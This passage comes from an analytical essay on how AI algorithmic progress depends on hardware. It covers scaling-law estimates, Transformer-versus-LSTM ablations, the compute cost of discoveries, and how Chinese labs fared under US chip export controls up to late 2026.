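Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens and *t* is the year of publication, counted from a starting year. Without the two terms in *t*, this is an ordinary scaling law, in which loss falls as the model and its training data grow. With them, each year lowers the loss as much as enlarging the model and the data, each by a fixed percentage. Since training compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, the two percentages together give the yearly growth in effective compute.

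Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula. In the one they preferred, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7 times per year. Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023, they put the total gain at about 22,000 times. (Later papers often quote this figure for 2012 to 2023.) Over the same period, the physical compute in training runs grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, hardware and spending therefore account for a little under two thirds of the growth in effective compute. In a separate estimate of how much each factor lowered the loss, larger models and datasets account for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement and algorithms for 5 to 40 percent.

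The estimated 22,000-fold gain is very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which over nine years gives a gain of anywhere from about 17 million-fold to about 190-fold. Ho and colleagues also warn that their data don't directly show even a 10,000-fold gain, because no one in 2014 trained a model large enough for the comparison.

The main difficulty is that compute and algorithms improved together. Suppose every model had used four times the compute of the models from the year before. Loss would then fall every year, and more compute and better algorithms would explain the fall equally well. Only models that depart from the trend, such as small models trained in later years, can separate the two effects. There are few of these models, and they often differ in other ways, such as how they split text into tokens. Parker Whitfill, one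 of the economists who estimated the elasticity for AI companies, argued in 2025 that correcting for the link between a model's compute and its measured efficiency might cut the estimated algorithmic progress about tenfold.

The formula also assumes that a method saves roughly the same proportion of compute at every model size. Ho and colleagues say this is probably false, since older designs can beat the Transformer in small models. They estimated the Transformer's gain at 7.2 times, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Hernandez and Brown compared a Transformer with a 2014 translation system and found a gain of 61 times. An eightfold disagreement about the most important invention of the period suggests that the true gain may depend on the size of the model.

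### Why newer estimates run from 3 to 60 times a year

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on whether governments will still be able to restrain AI, gives the range of estimates as 3 to 60 times per year. Over two years, that compounds to a 9-fold gain at the low rate and a 3,600-fold gain at the high rate.

Several estimates cluster near the bottom of the range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two besides that of Ho and colleagues. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed about fourfold per year in 2025. A study of prices for open models, which anyone can download, found about threefold after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The high estimate is 16 to 60 times per year for models from 2023 to 2025. It comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned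 with the risks of advanced AI.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of training. Ho and colleagues looked only at pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's figure includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length. Training a model to reason can raise its scores substantially with little extra training compute, but the model then uses far more compute for each answer, which offsets some of the measured saving in training.

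The estimates also depend on which models are included. Ho and colleagues fitted all the models in their sample, while MIRI's estimate uses only those that reached a given score with less training compute than any earlier model. A model may set such a record because its developer used a better method or because the developer prepared closely for the tests in question. A small model may also have learned partly from text that a larger one wrote, and the calculation then leaves out the larger model's training compute.

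Better data is another source of disagreement. Ho and colleagues could not separate it from better algorithms, so their figure covers both. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, held data and model size fixed and found a gain of only about 1.6 times per year, below Barnett's range. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, suggests that data quality may account for most of the progress. Ho estimates the overall gain at severalfold per year, possibly tenfold or more, and says that changing the assumptions can shift some estimates almost tenfold.

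These figures measure how quickly the computing power needed for an existing capability falls, not how quickly AI would improve on a fixed stock of chips. A developer with a larger budget has usually reached that capability first.

### Taking the gain apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, since revised), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain as the combined effect of separate improvements. They began with ablations, which remove or replace one component of a system to measure its effect. They used a Transformer with 3.6 million weights, tiny by current standards, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss with the older version of each component.

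Most of the gains were small. A newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) gave a gain of 1.17, and a newer method of encoding each token's position in the text gave 1.44. The choice of step-size schedule made less than 5 percent difference. The two largest gains were 1.87, from rescaling the signals before each block of layers instead of after it, and 1.67, from a better rule for updating the weights.

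The gains also overlapped, so multiplying them together overstated their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues compared their full modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017. Based on the product of the separate gains, the Transformer should have needed 21.7 times less compute, but the measured figure was 7.9. When the team reversed four later improvements to the Transformer at once, the separate gains multiplied to 3.55, but the measured difference was 1.33.

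They compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine in a modern car. The car would perform worse than the Model T itself, because its other parts don't suit the engine. Testing a part by swapping in its older version therefore exaggerates how much the newer one contributed. Any list that gives each invention its own multiplier may exaggerate in the same way.

The total at this small size came to about 76, leaving most of the 22,000 unaccounted for, even with generous allowances from other studies for better data, better tokenization and mixture-of-experts designs.

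### A gain that grows with scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing part in larger models. They trained LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward, and Transformers, which relate all the tokens in a passage to one another at once. The models came in a range of sizes, up to 20.5 million weights for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers. The researchers then fitted a curve for each type to the best results at each level of compute. The loss above an unavoidable minimum of 1.9 fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers.

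Because the exponents differ, the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. By these figures, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its compute-equivalent gain by about 2.4. Within the experiments, the gain rose from 7.9 at a high loss to 29 at a lower one. Extrapolating the curves to 2017 compute budgets gives a gain of about 77. An early Transformer without the later improvements had an exponent of 0.089, nearly the same as the modern version's, so those improvements saved about the same proportion of compute at every size.

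The other change that depends on scale is a correction to the rule for dividing compute between model size and data. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended using most additional compute for larger models and relatively little for more data. With 100 times the compute, their rule makes the model about 29 times larger and the dataset 3.5 times larger. DeepMind researchers showed in 2022 that both should grow tenfold. The two rules give similar results for small models, but following the wrong one wastes more compute as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction using published formulas, assuming that developers had followed the earlier rule.

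Extending all the curves to a typical large training run of 2023, 1.3 × 10²² operations, they arrived at this breakdown:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The first two rows together make up the 88 percent that they attribute to scale-dependent changes. That is a share of the 3,360-fold gain they could reconstruct. Of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, the same two changes would account for about 72 percent, and the factor of 6.5 between the two totals would remain unexplained. But if Whitfill's correction is right, 22,000 is too high and the expected gain is about 3,360.

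Most of this is extrapolation. A Transformer with 29 million weights, trained on 40 tokens per weight as theirs were, uses about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the curves extend to about 65,000 times as many operations as the largest experiment used. If the curves still passed through the measured results at 10¹⁶ operations, the total would be 485 with a gap between the exponents 25 percent smaller, and 35,860 with a gap 25 percent larger. The first version of the paper gave 6,930. DeepMind's researchers, using different data and larger models, had measured an exponent of 0.154 for Transformers. The two studies' exponents for Transformers therefore differ by more than the exponents for Transformers and LSTMs do within one of the studies. Nobody has put comparable effort into tuning large LSTMs, and better tuning might narrow the gap.

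The direction of the result is more certain than its size. The advantage more than tripled within the measured range, and the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the logarithmic gain in every variation Gundlach and colleagues tried with the exponent gap up to 25 percent smaller or larger. The numbers are so large partly because of how the advantage is measured. On the fitted curves, switching to a Transformer lowers the loss by a little over half a point both at 10¹⁶ operations and at the 2023 budget, but at the larger budget an LSTM would need vastly more compute to achieve the same reduction.

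Scale dependence also makes the yearly rate of algorithmic progress ambiguous. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that grow every year but are otherwise identical. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63 percent a year without any new invention, simply because the models get larger. Relative to ordinary Transformers, it stays at a constant factor of two, so the measured rate of progress is zero.

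### Which improvements work at any size

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues divide advances by whether their benefits depend on scale. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at every compute budget, and compute-dependent if it does little for small models, or even harms them, but helps large ones a great deal. From published results, they estimated gains of 20 to 50 for the Transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts designs, both of which they class as compute-dependent. The compute-independent advances they reviewed had gains below 2.

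They then tested five methods in copies of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, at two sizes. A figure above 1 means that the method saved compute:

| Method | Their classification | 50 million weights | 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (rescaling signals between layers) | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encoding the position of tokens) | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
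| FlashAttention (moving less data within the chip) | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (storing less data per token) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (comparing fewer pairs of tokens) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues take the table as support for their division, and it does show that some methods look harmful in a small model and about neutral in one twice the size. But neither dependent method produced a gain, and the combined gain of the independent ones fell by almost half, though methods that work equally well at any size should give similar gains in both models. The models also trained for only 50,000 steps, when the larger one would have needed about 600,000 to finish. The entry for sparse attention with 110 million weights is hard to reconcile with the rest, because that model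 reached a lower loss than the unmodified one, which by their own definition should give a figure above 1.

Measurements that count only operations also miss software improvements such as FlashAttention, which shortens experiments by addressing the memory bandwidth problem. FlashAttention performs almost the same arithmetic as before, so its compute-equivalent gain is about 1, yet it cut training time for the larger model from 484 minutes to 320.

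Sanderson and colleagues conclude that language models could still improve if the world's compute stopped growing. They are probably right, but their figures suggest the improvement would be modest. A combined gain of 3.5 equals a little over a year of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues report, and a laboratory that already uses all three methods cannot get that gain again.

### Old methods on new machines

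A more direct test is to run old software on new computers and new software on old ones. Ho and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment on programs that decide whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true together. Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider ran programs from 2019 on a computer from about 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on a computer from 2019. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, which suggests that better methods and better hardware had contributed about equally to progress in this field over those twenty years.

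Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, did something similar in 2022 with a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. The network had 9,760 weights and 7,291 training images. Training had taken three days on a workstation, and Karpathy's laptop needed about 90 seconds, some 3,000 times less. The faster computer did not make the network more accurate, however. Even extra passes through the same images barely helped. Karpathy then tried newer methods, more data, and both:

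| Methods | Training images | Errors on 2,007 test images |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 7,291 | 82 |
| 1989 | 50,000 | 54 |
| Modern | 7,291 | 32 |
| Modern | 50,000 | 24 |

The original images are lost, so he used a similar set. The 1989 team had reported 102 errors on theirs. Most of the gain from modern methods came from shifting the images slightly to create variety and from randomly switching off parts of the network during training. These methods nearly quadrupled the training time, to almost 12 days on the 1989 workstation. Training on the 50,000 images with the old methods took 30 times the original computation, or about three months on that workstation. In 1989, then, better methods would have reduced errors with less computation than more data would have, but nobody had those methods yet.

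Karpathy then ran out of ideas. Several important later inventions help only in much larger networks, and a small Transformer did no better than the old design. He concluded that if he had travelled back to 1989, he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to keep making progress. He could also test each idea in minutes, while each test would have taken days in 1989.

Chess gives a similar result with cleaner numbers. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares two versions of Stockfish, from 2013 and 2021. The older version needs 32 times the compute to play as well as the newer one. Over those eight years, good home computers became about 8 times as fast at running the program. On a logarithmic scale, hardware therefore supplied three eighths of the progress and software five eighths. The post's own estimate of hardware's share is 30 to 50 percent, based on how much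 of the gap in playing strength an eightfold speedup closes. All the games were very fast, so the split may differ in slow ones.

Over longer periods, the result depends on whether a new program runs on old hardware or an old program runs on new hardware. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that Stockfish 8, rated about 3,400 under tournament conditions, would still reach about 3,000 on a home computer from 1997. An old program gains much less from modern hardware. Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games it played against Stockfish on a modern computer, because the hardware could not make up for its methods.

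*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes testing the computer chess champion of 1995 and a recent version of Stockfish, each on both 1995 and recent hardware. This would show whether newer programs are better in general or only better at using fast machines. The nearest equivalent for language models is a set of experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, which suggest that much of the improvement depends on fast hardware.

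### Insight and hardware as joint causes

If the largest algorithmic gains appear only at scale, algorithmic progress depends partly on hardware. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the methods of the decade they studied would have made a laboratory limited to 10¹⁶ operations per training run only about 20 times as efficient. Moore's law alone would have given that laboratory 32 times as much hardware for the same money over ten years. At the compute budgets of 2023, the same methods increased efficiency thousands of times. Growth in compute produced most of the difference between these gains in efficiency, although measurements like that of Ho and colleagues count it as algorithmic progress.

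Those who see insight as the bottleneck can reply that someone still had to find the Transformer. Without it, developers in 2023 would have needed about 352 times the compute to do as well. The compute in notable training runs was growing about fourfold a year, so reaching that level would have taken roughly four more years. The true delay would probably have been longer, because an LSTM has to process text in order and so cannot make full use of a large cluster. Even Sutton says that massive computation paid off once "a means was found to put it to good use".

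The strength of the reply depends on whether people can recognise such a method without large machines. Gundlach and colleagues warn that they may not, since an invention that works well at scale can look modest or even harmful in a small test. The correction to OpenAI's scaling rule supports this warning, because the mistake arose partly from experiments on models that were too small. But in the group's own experiments, the Transformer was already 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at the smallest compute budgets, so a laboratory with very little hardware would have noticed the advantage, though not how valuable the Transformer would become.

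The measurements favour the more pessimistic economic models of what happens if the supply of chips stops growing. Davidson and Houlden lowered their estimate of how fast software could improve, from 3 to 1.7, because researchers with fixed hardware would lose the easy improvements that larger machines make available. If scale-dependent methods produced most of the past gain, that reduction may be too small. AI researchers confined to existing chips could still look for another change as large as the one from LSTMs to Transformers, but they could not expect its value to keep rising as the Transformer's did whenever someone built a larger cluster.

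## Discoveries made with little hardware

The Google team that introduced the Transformer in 2017 trained every model for its paper on one machine with eight P100s, NVIDIA chips of the time, using about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total. A single modern chip, the H100, could do the same work in 28 hours at 40 percent of its peak speed. If most good methods take this little computing power to find, a shortage of hardware need not slow the search for new ones.

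### What past discoveries cost

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, MIRI researcher Barnett (2025) investigated how typical the Transformer was. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3, including those carried over from earlier versions. He chose these models because they were the most capable open models when released and their developers had described the training in detail.

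For each innovation, Barnett went back to the paper that introduced it and estimated two quantities. The first was the total number of operations, which he found by adding up the training compute of every model in the paper. The second was the combined peak speed of the chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations. Most of these were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so their inventors could test them without training a whole model. The table gives some examples, with the hardware converted into H100s:

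| Innovation | Year | Total operations | Hardware (H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splitting text into common fragments) | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08 |
| AdamW (a rule for updating weights) | 2017 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.3 |
| ZeRO (dividing training memory among chips) | 2019 | Negligible | 50 |
| Better balance between model size and data | 2022 | 1 × 10²³ | Unknown |
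| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| FP8-LM (training with 8-bit numbers) | 2023 | 1 × 10²³ | 16 |
| Multi-head latent attention (storing less data per token) | 2024 | 2 × 10²³ | Unknown |

Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under each of two limits on compute. About half could still have appeared if no project had been able to use more than about 2 × 10²¹ operations, the amount it took to train OpenAI's GPT-2. A limit of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. He concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

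However, the innovations that fit under the limit are mostly old. All eight entries from 2024 used at least as much compute as GPT-2's training, and seven used more than 30 times as much. Leaving out the innovations with negligible compute, Barnett found that the operations per innovation grew by a factor of 2.5 per year (95 percent interval 1.9 to 3.4), while the hardware grew by a factor of 2.1. Since a dollar bought only about 1.3 times as much computing speed as the year before, researchers were also spending more. If these trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s.

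Researchers tend to use whatever machines they have, so this growth does not prove that good ideas need more compute than they used to. It was also slower than the roughly fivefold annual growth of the largest training runs. Relative to those runs, the typical published experiment shrank by about half each year, which is further evidence against the view that only near-frontier experiments matter.

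The result for eight H100s is weaker than the one for GPT-2's compute. Barnett could not determine the hardware for 13 innovations, including six of the seven that took more than 10²³ operations. Eight H100s at 40 percent utilisation would need a year for 10²³ operations, so few researchers would have attempted these six projects on so little hardware. However, a laboratory limited to eight H100s would have little use for some of the innovations that took more hardware to develop, such as seven of the nine methods for spreading training over many chips.

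### Costs missing from the catalogue

Barnett's totals leave out failed attempts and early trials, because published papers describe experiments that worked. The omitted runs may have used much more compute than the successes. The main result is fairly robust to this omission. If every project took ten times the operations in its paper, the number that fit within GPT-2's compute would fall from about 21 to 15, partly because the nine innovations with negligible compute would still qualify.

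Confirming that a method works in large models can also take more compute than inventing it. One entry in the catalogue is fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to fill a gap in a text. The original experiments took 6.6 × 10²² operations, and DeepSeek later used 8.6 × 10²² to check the method. Most entries leave out such follow-up work. They also leave out the earlier research that each innovation built on, which researchers under a compute limit would have had to do as well.

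Barnett used public sources, so he missed innovations that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic kept secret. These companies run the largest experiments, and their unpublished methods may have taken more compute to find. He also left out post-training, including reinforcement learning, which now takes up much of companies' compute.

Researchers with plenty of chips also have little reason to economise, so they may need less compute than Barnett's figures imply. Under a strict limit, they would test ideas on smaller models, abandon unpromising experiments sooner and perhaps look for different kinds of methods. Barnett therefore regards his estimates as a minimum for the compute researchers used, but not for the compute they needed.

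Counting innovations also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer. Two changes account for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. The Transformer fits easily within GPT-2's compute, while the correction to the balance between model size and data took about 55 times GPT-2's compute. Barnett provides good evidence that people with few chips can invent useful methods, but it is less clear that they could tell which of those methods would matter most in a large model.

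### Research at universities

University researchers already work under limits like the ones Barnett imagined. He attributes seven of the 36 innovations to universities, among them AdamW and FlashAttention. The five from 2022 or earlier each used less compute than GPT-2 and the equivalent of fewer than three H100s. The two later ones were far larger. A method for dividing long texts among chips used the equivalent of 400 H100s, and a study of training data took more than 10²³ operations. Seven cases are too few to establish a trend, but they fit the general rise in the compute used for experiments.

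Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed academics about their hardware and then used 2,000 GPU-hours to measure how long it would take to train well-known models on it. One of these was Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, which its developers had trained on 64 GPUs in three days. By looking for the settings that made the best use of each chip, Khandelwal and colleagues found that four GPUs could do the same training in 18 days, which is 72 GPU-days instead of 192.

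Pythia-1B learned from about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, almost as many as GPT-2's. A university group with four GPUs can therefore run one experiment at the size of Barnett's limit in under three weeks. But if a project needs ten such experiments, each depending on the last, it takes six months on four GPUs and one month on 64. The university group can still make the discovery, but a better-equipped competitor working on the same idea would probably make it first.

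### DeepSeek and the export controls

US export controls on China have created a larger, unintended test of scarcity. Since 2022, companies have needed an American licence to ship H100s to China, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The US and Dutch governments also block sales of the most advanced chip-making machines, and the US has banned sales of high-bandwidth memory since December 2024. Chinese companies have capable researchers and want to build the same kind of AI as their American rivals, so their results give some idea of how a shortage of chips affects progress.

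The best-known case is DeepSeek, which released V3 in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 a month later. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of NVIDIA's H100 made for China, with links between chips less than half as fast. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $6 million, excluding earlier experiments. Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixth as many as GPT-4. The March 2025 version of V3 scored 137 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, two points below xAI's Grok 3, which was released in February 2025 and used about 100 times as much compute.

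V3 looks especially efficient next to Grok 3, because other American models reached similar scores with much less compute than Grok 3. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 140 after training with 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations. A company with plenty of chips could also train a good model with little compute, though by then OpenAI had been able to learn from V3 for more than seven months.

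In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek's engineers describe how they adapted the model to their hardware. Several of their methods address limits of the kinds that slow training or the generation of text:

- The mixture-of-experts design saves arithmetic on each token.
- Multi-head latent attention compresses the record the model keeps of earlier tokens, so the record takes up less memory and the chips have less data to read.
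- Training partly with 8-bit numbers makes the arithmetic cheaper and reduces the data that chips have to move.
- Multi-token prediction trains the model to guess several tokens ahead. The guesses can then serve for speculative decoding.
- A network with two layers of switches connects the chips at lower cost.

These limits affect American companies too, and many of the solutions came from outside China. By Barnett's count, DeepSeek invented five of the 17 innovations in V3. Researchers in the United States and Europe, who faced no export controls, had already published versions of 8-bit training and multi-token prediction. Most of the methods did not arise from DeepSeek's hardware shortage, though the shortage gave it a strong reason to combine them in one large model.

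DeepSeek's hardware was also scarce only compared with that of its largest rivals. The published experiments for its five innovations used a total of 5.4 × 10²³ operations, about a sixth of V3's final training run. Those for multi-head latent attention alone used nearly 4,000 times as many operations as the Transformer paper. DeepSeek's work is therefore evidence of what companies with thousands of chips can do, but weak evidence of what a university group could do.

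Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than a lack of money. Chinese authorities had urged DeepSeek to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. The company could not complete a successful training run on them, even with a team of Huawei engineers in its offices, according to Financial Times sources cited in eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles*. It went back to NVIDIA chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference, and R2 missed its expected release in May 2025. Industry analysts blamed unstable hardware, slow connections between chips and immature software, so a cluster's raw computing power was only part of the problem.

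### How far Chinese models trail

If ingenuity had fully made up for the missing chips, the best Chinese models would be as good as the best American ones. Epoch AI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute have measured how long Chinese developers take to match the level of an American model. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports the two government bodies' findings, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives Epoch AI's more recent estimate.

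| Source | Chinese models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Leading models since 2023 | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, late 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The estimates agree fairly well on the size of the lag but not on whether it is growing. The UK institute reported that the lag had shrunk from between six and ten months for most of 2025, while CAISI saw it widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that an index from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant lag.

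A single release can change the rankings of AI models within weeks. In July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index. It had dropped to ninth by mid-September as American companies released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47.

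Some tests make the difference look much smaller. In October 2026, a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis put the gap at 3 percent, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. A percentage of a test score cannot be converted into months, and models with similar averages may differ greatly on hard tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17 and the best American models got to between steps 28 and 29. In a separate test on 41 software flaws, the American models took full control of the target in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. Those tasks cover only cybersecurity, though, and a developer may have put less effort into that field.

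### Why the lag is so short

The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. When progress is fast, a large difference in hardware corresponds to a fairly small difference in time. If effective compute grows 10.7 times per year, as Epoch AI measured, a developer with the same methods and a sixteenth of the hardware reaches any given level 14 months after the leader. 80,000 Hours cites a similar estimate of 13 months. Chinese companies are only six or seven months behind, which leaves open how they made up about half of the expected lag.

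Part of the explanation is that Chinese companies have used more American hardware than the controls were meant to allow. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies bought more than a million NVIDIA graphics cards in 2026 that were just weak enough to fall outside the rules. One smuggling network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips, some of them relabelled with an invented brand. Renting was the largest source of this hardware. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending the data over the internet to the roughly 300 servers they had rented there could have taken months.

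Chinese companies also learn from American models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, told a US Senate committee that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies doing this. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Distillation might appeal to these companies because it can make a small model more capable. In an experiment described in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after training on 800,000 examples from the company's largest model.

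The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that distillation closes about half of the gap and is worth as much as having four times as many chips. At the growth rate above, a fourfold difference in compute corresponds to seven months, so the two parts of the estimate are consistent. But the estimate could still be wrong about the cause, because any better method that Chinese researchers found for themselves would also shorten the lag, and its effect would be easy to mistake for that of distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post, accepts that answers from leading models are a useful starting point for training a model to reason, but argues that distillation is far from the main source of Chinese progress. Moonshot has said that K3 improved because of changes to its architecture.

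ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* prefers the term "drafting", after the way cyclists save effort by riding behind the leader. Besides distilling, a follower can read published research, buy the same training tasks once they become cheaper, and concentrate on methods that others have shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that without these advantages Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind. Knowing that a method works at scale matters a great deal for hardware needs, because the follower can skip the experiments needed to find out.

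Differences in talent are another complication. The chip shortage partly causes them, so some of the harm from scarce hardware may look like a shortage of researchers. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, but many work for American companies. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much as American ones, and because they have little compute to spare, they can give researchers less freedom to try new ideas.

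### Lost time or forced efficiency

Some observers think the controls have partly backfired. An analyst told DW that they had forced Chinese laboratories to be "more creative and efficient". In Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence attributes China's progress to growing expertise and to researchers' skill at adapting models to the available hardware.

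Epoch AI's data provide some evidence for this view. Between December 2024 and November 2025, most leading Chinese models took between 3.4 × 10²⁴ and 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. R1 scored 139 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 in November with about the same training compute. Chinese developers were getting more out of each operation. However, some of the gain may have come from distillation or from using more compute for each answer, and the companies may have had more chips for experiments by the end of the period.

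Greater efficiency does not mean that the shortage helped overall. If the shortage had helped, Chinese companies would have little reason to rent servers abroad or carry data there in suitcases. The methods DeepSeek used to save compute would also have let it train a better model on a larger cluster. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, tentatively estimates in *Why America Wins* that the controls make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. Anthropic goes further and argues that a lack of compute is what prevents Chinese laboratories from keeping up, but it competes with them and has campaigned for stricter controls.

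A stricter rule now provides a better test. Since 19 November 2026, data centres outside the United States have needed a licence to provide companies based in China with computing power from advanced American chips beyond the equivalent of about 750 H100s. Moonshot rents most of its computing power abroad. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that if the company lost all of that access, it expected major releases to come at least twelve months apart instead of six. Chinese data centres could not make up the difference. The same person thought Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027.

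Every innovation in Barnett's catalogue for which the hardware is known was made with the equivalent of fewer than 750 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, a cluster of that size could repeat V3's training in about 130 days, but a run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years. A company limited to such a cluster could keep testing ideas like those in the catalogue, but not at the scale of the largest current models.

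The first delays are hard to attribute to the rule. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November. One person familiar with the matter blamed better American defences against distillation for part of the delay, and expected the new rule to push the release into 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that he expects the defences to slow post-training, and with it the smaller releases between flagship models, while the loss of rented chips would mainly affect the large pre-training runs.

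Z.ai's response shows how scarce hardware can encourage efficiency. In November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights and a new design. The company says it matches models with 2 to 3 trillion weights. If independent tests confirm this, Z.ai will have recovered much of what it lost by postponing the larger model, though the new design would presumably have improved that model too.

Chinese hardware will not fill the gap soon. Huawei's coming Ascend 950DT has half the memory of NVIDIA's Rubin and about a fifth of its memory bandwidth. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that China might need 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, the leading Chinese chip at the time, to match 100,000 B200s. The larger cluster would use more energy, and its work would be harder to divide up. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be a critical year for finding out whether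 Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

The export controls have probably delayed Chinese companies by months rather than years, and they have not stopped those companies from inventing good methods. But every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI. Chinese developers have shown that a company with much less hardware can closely follow a leader that has already found out what works, but no company has yet shown that it could lead with so little hardware.

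## Observations inside AI companies

The American companies that Chinese developers follow have far more chips, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a hardware shortage still slows these companies' research. The nonprofit METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of unusually close access to Anthropic's records and staff, although Anthropic removed much of the evidence before publication.

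### METR's assessment of Anthropic

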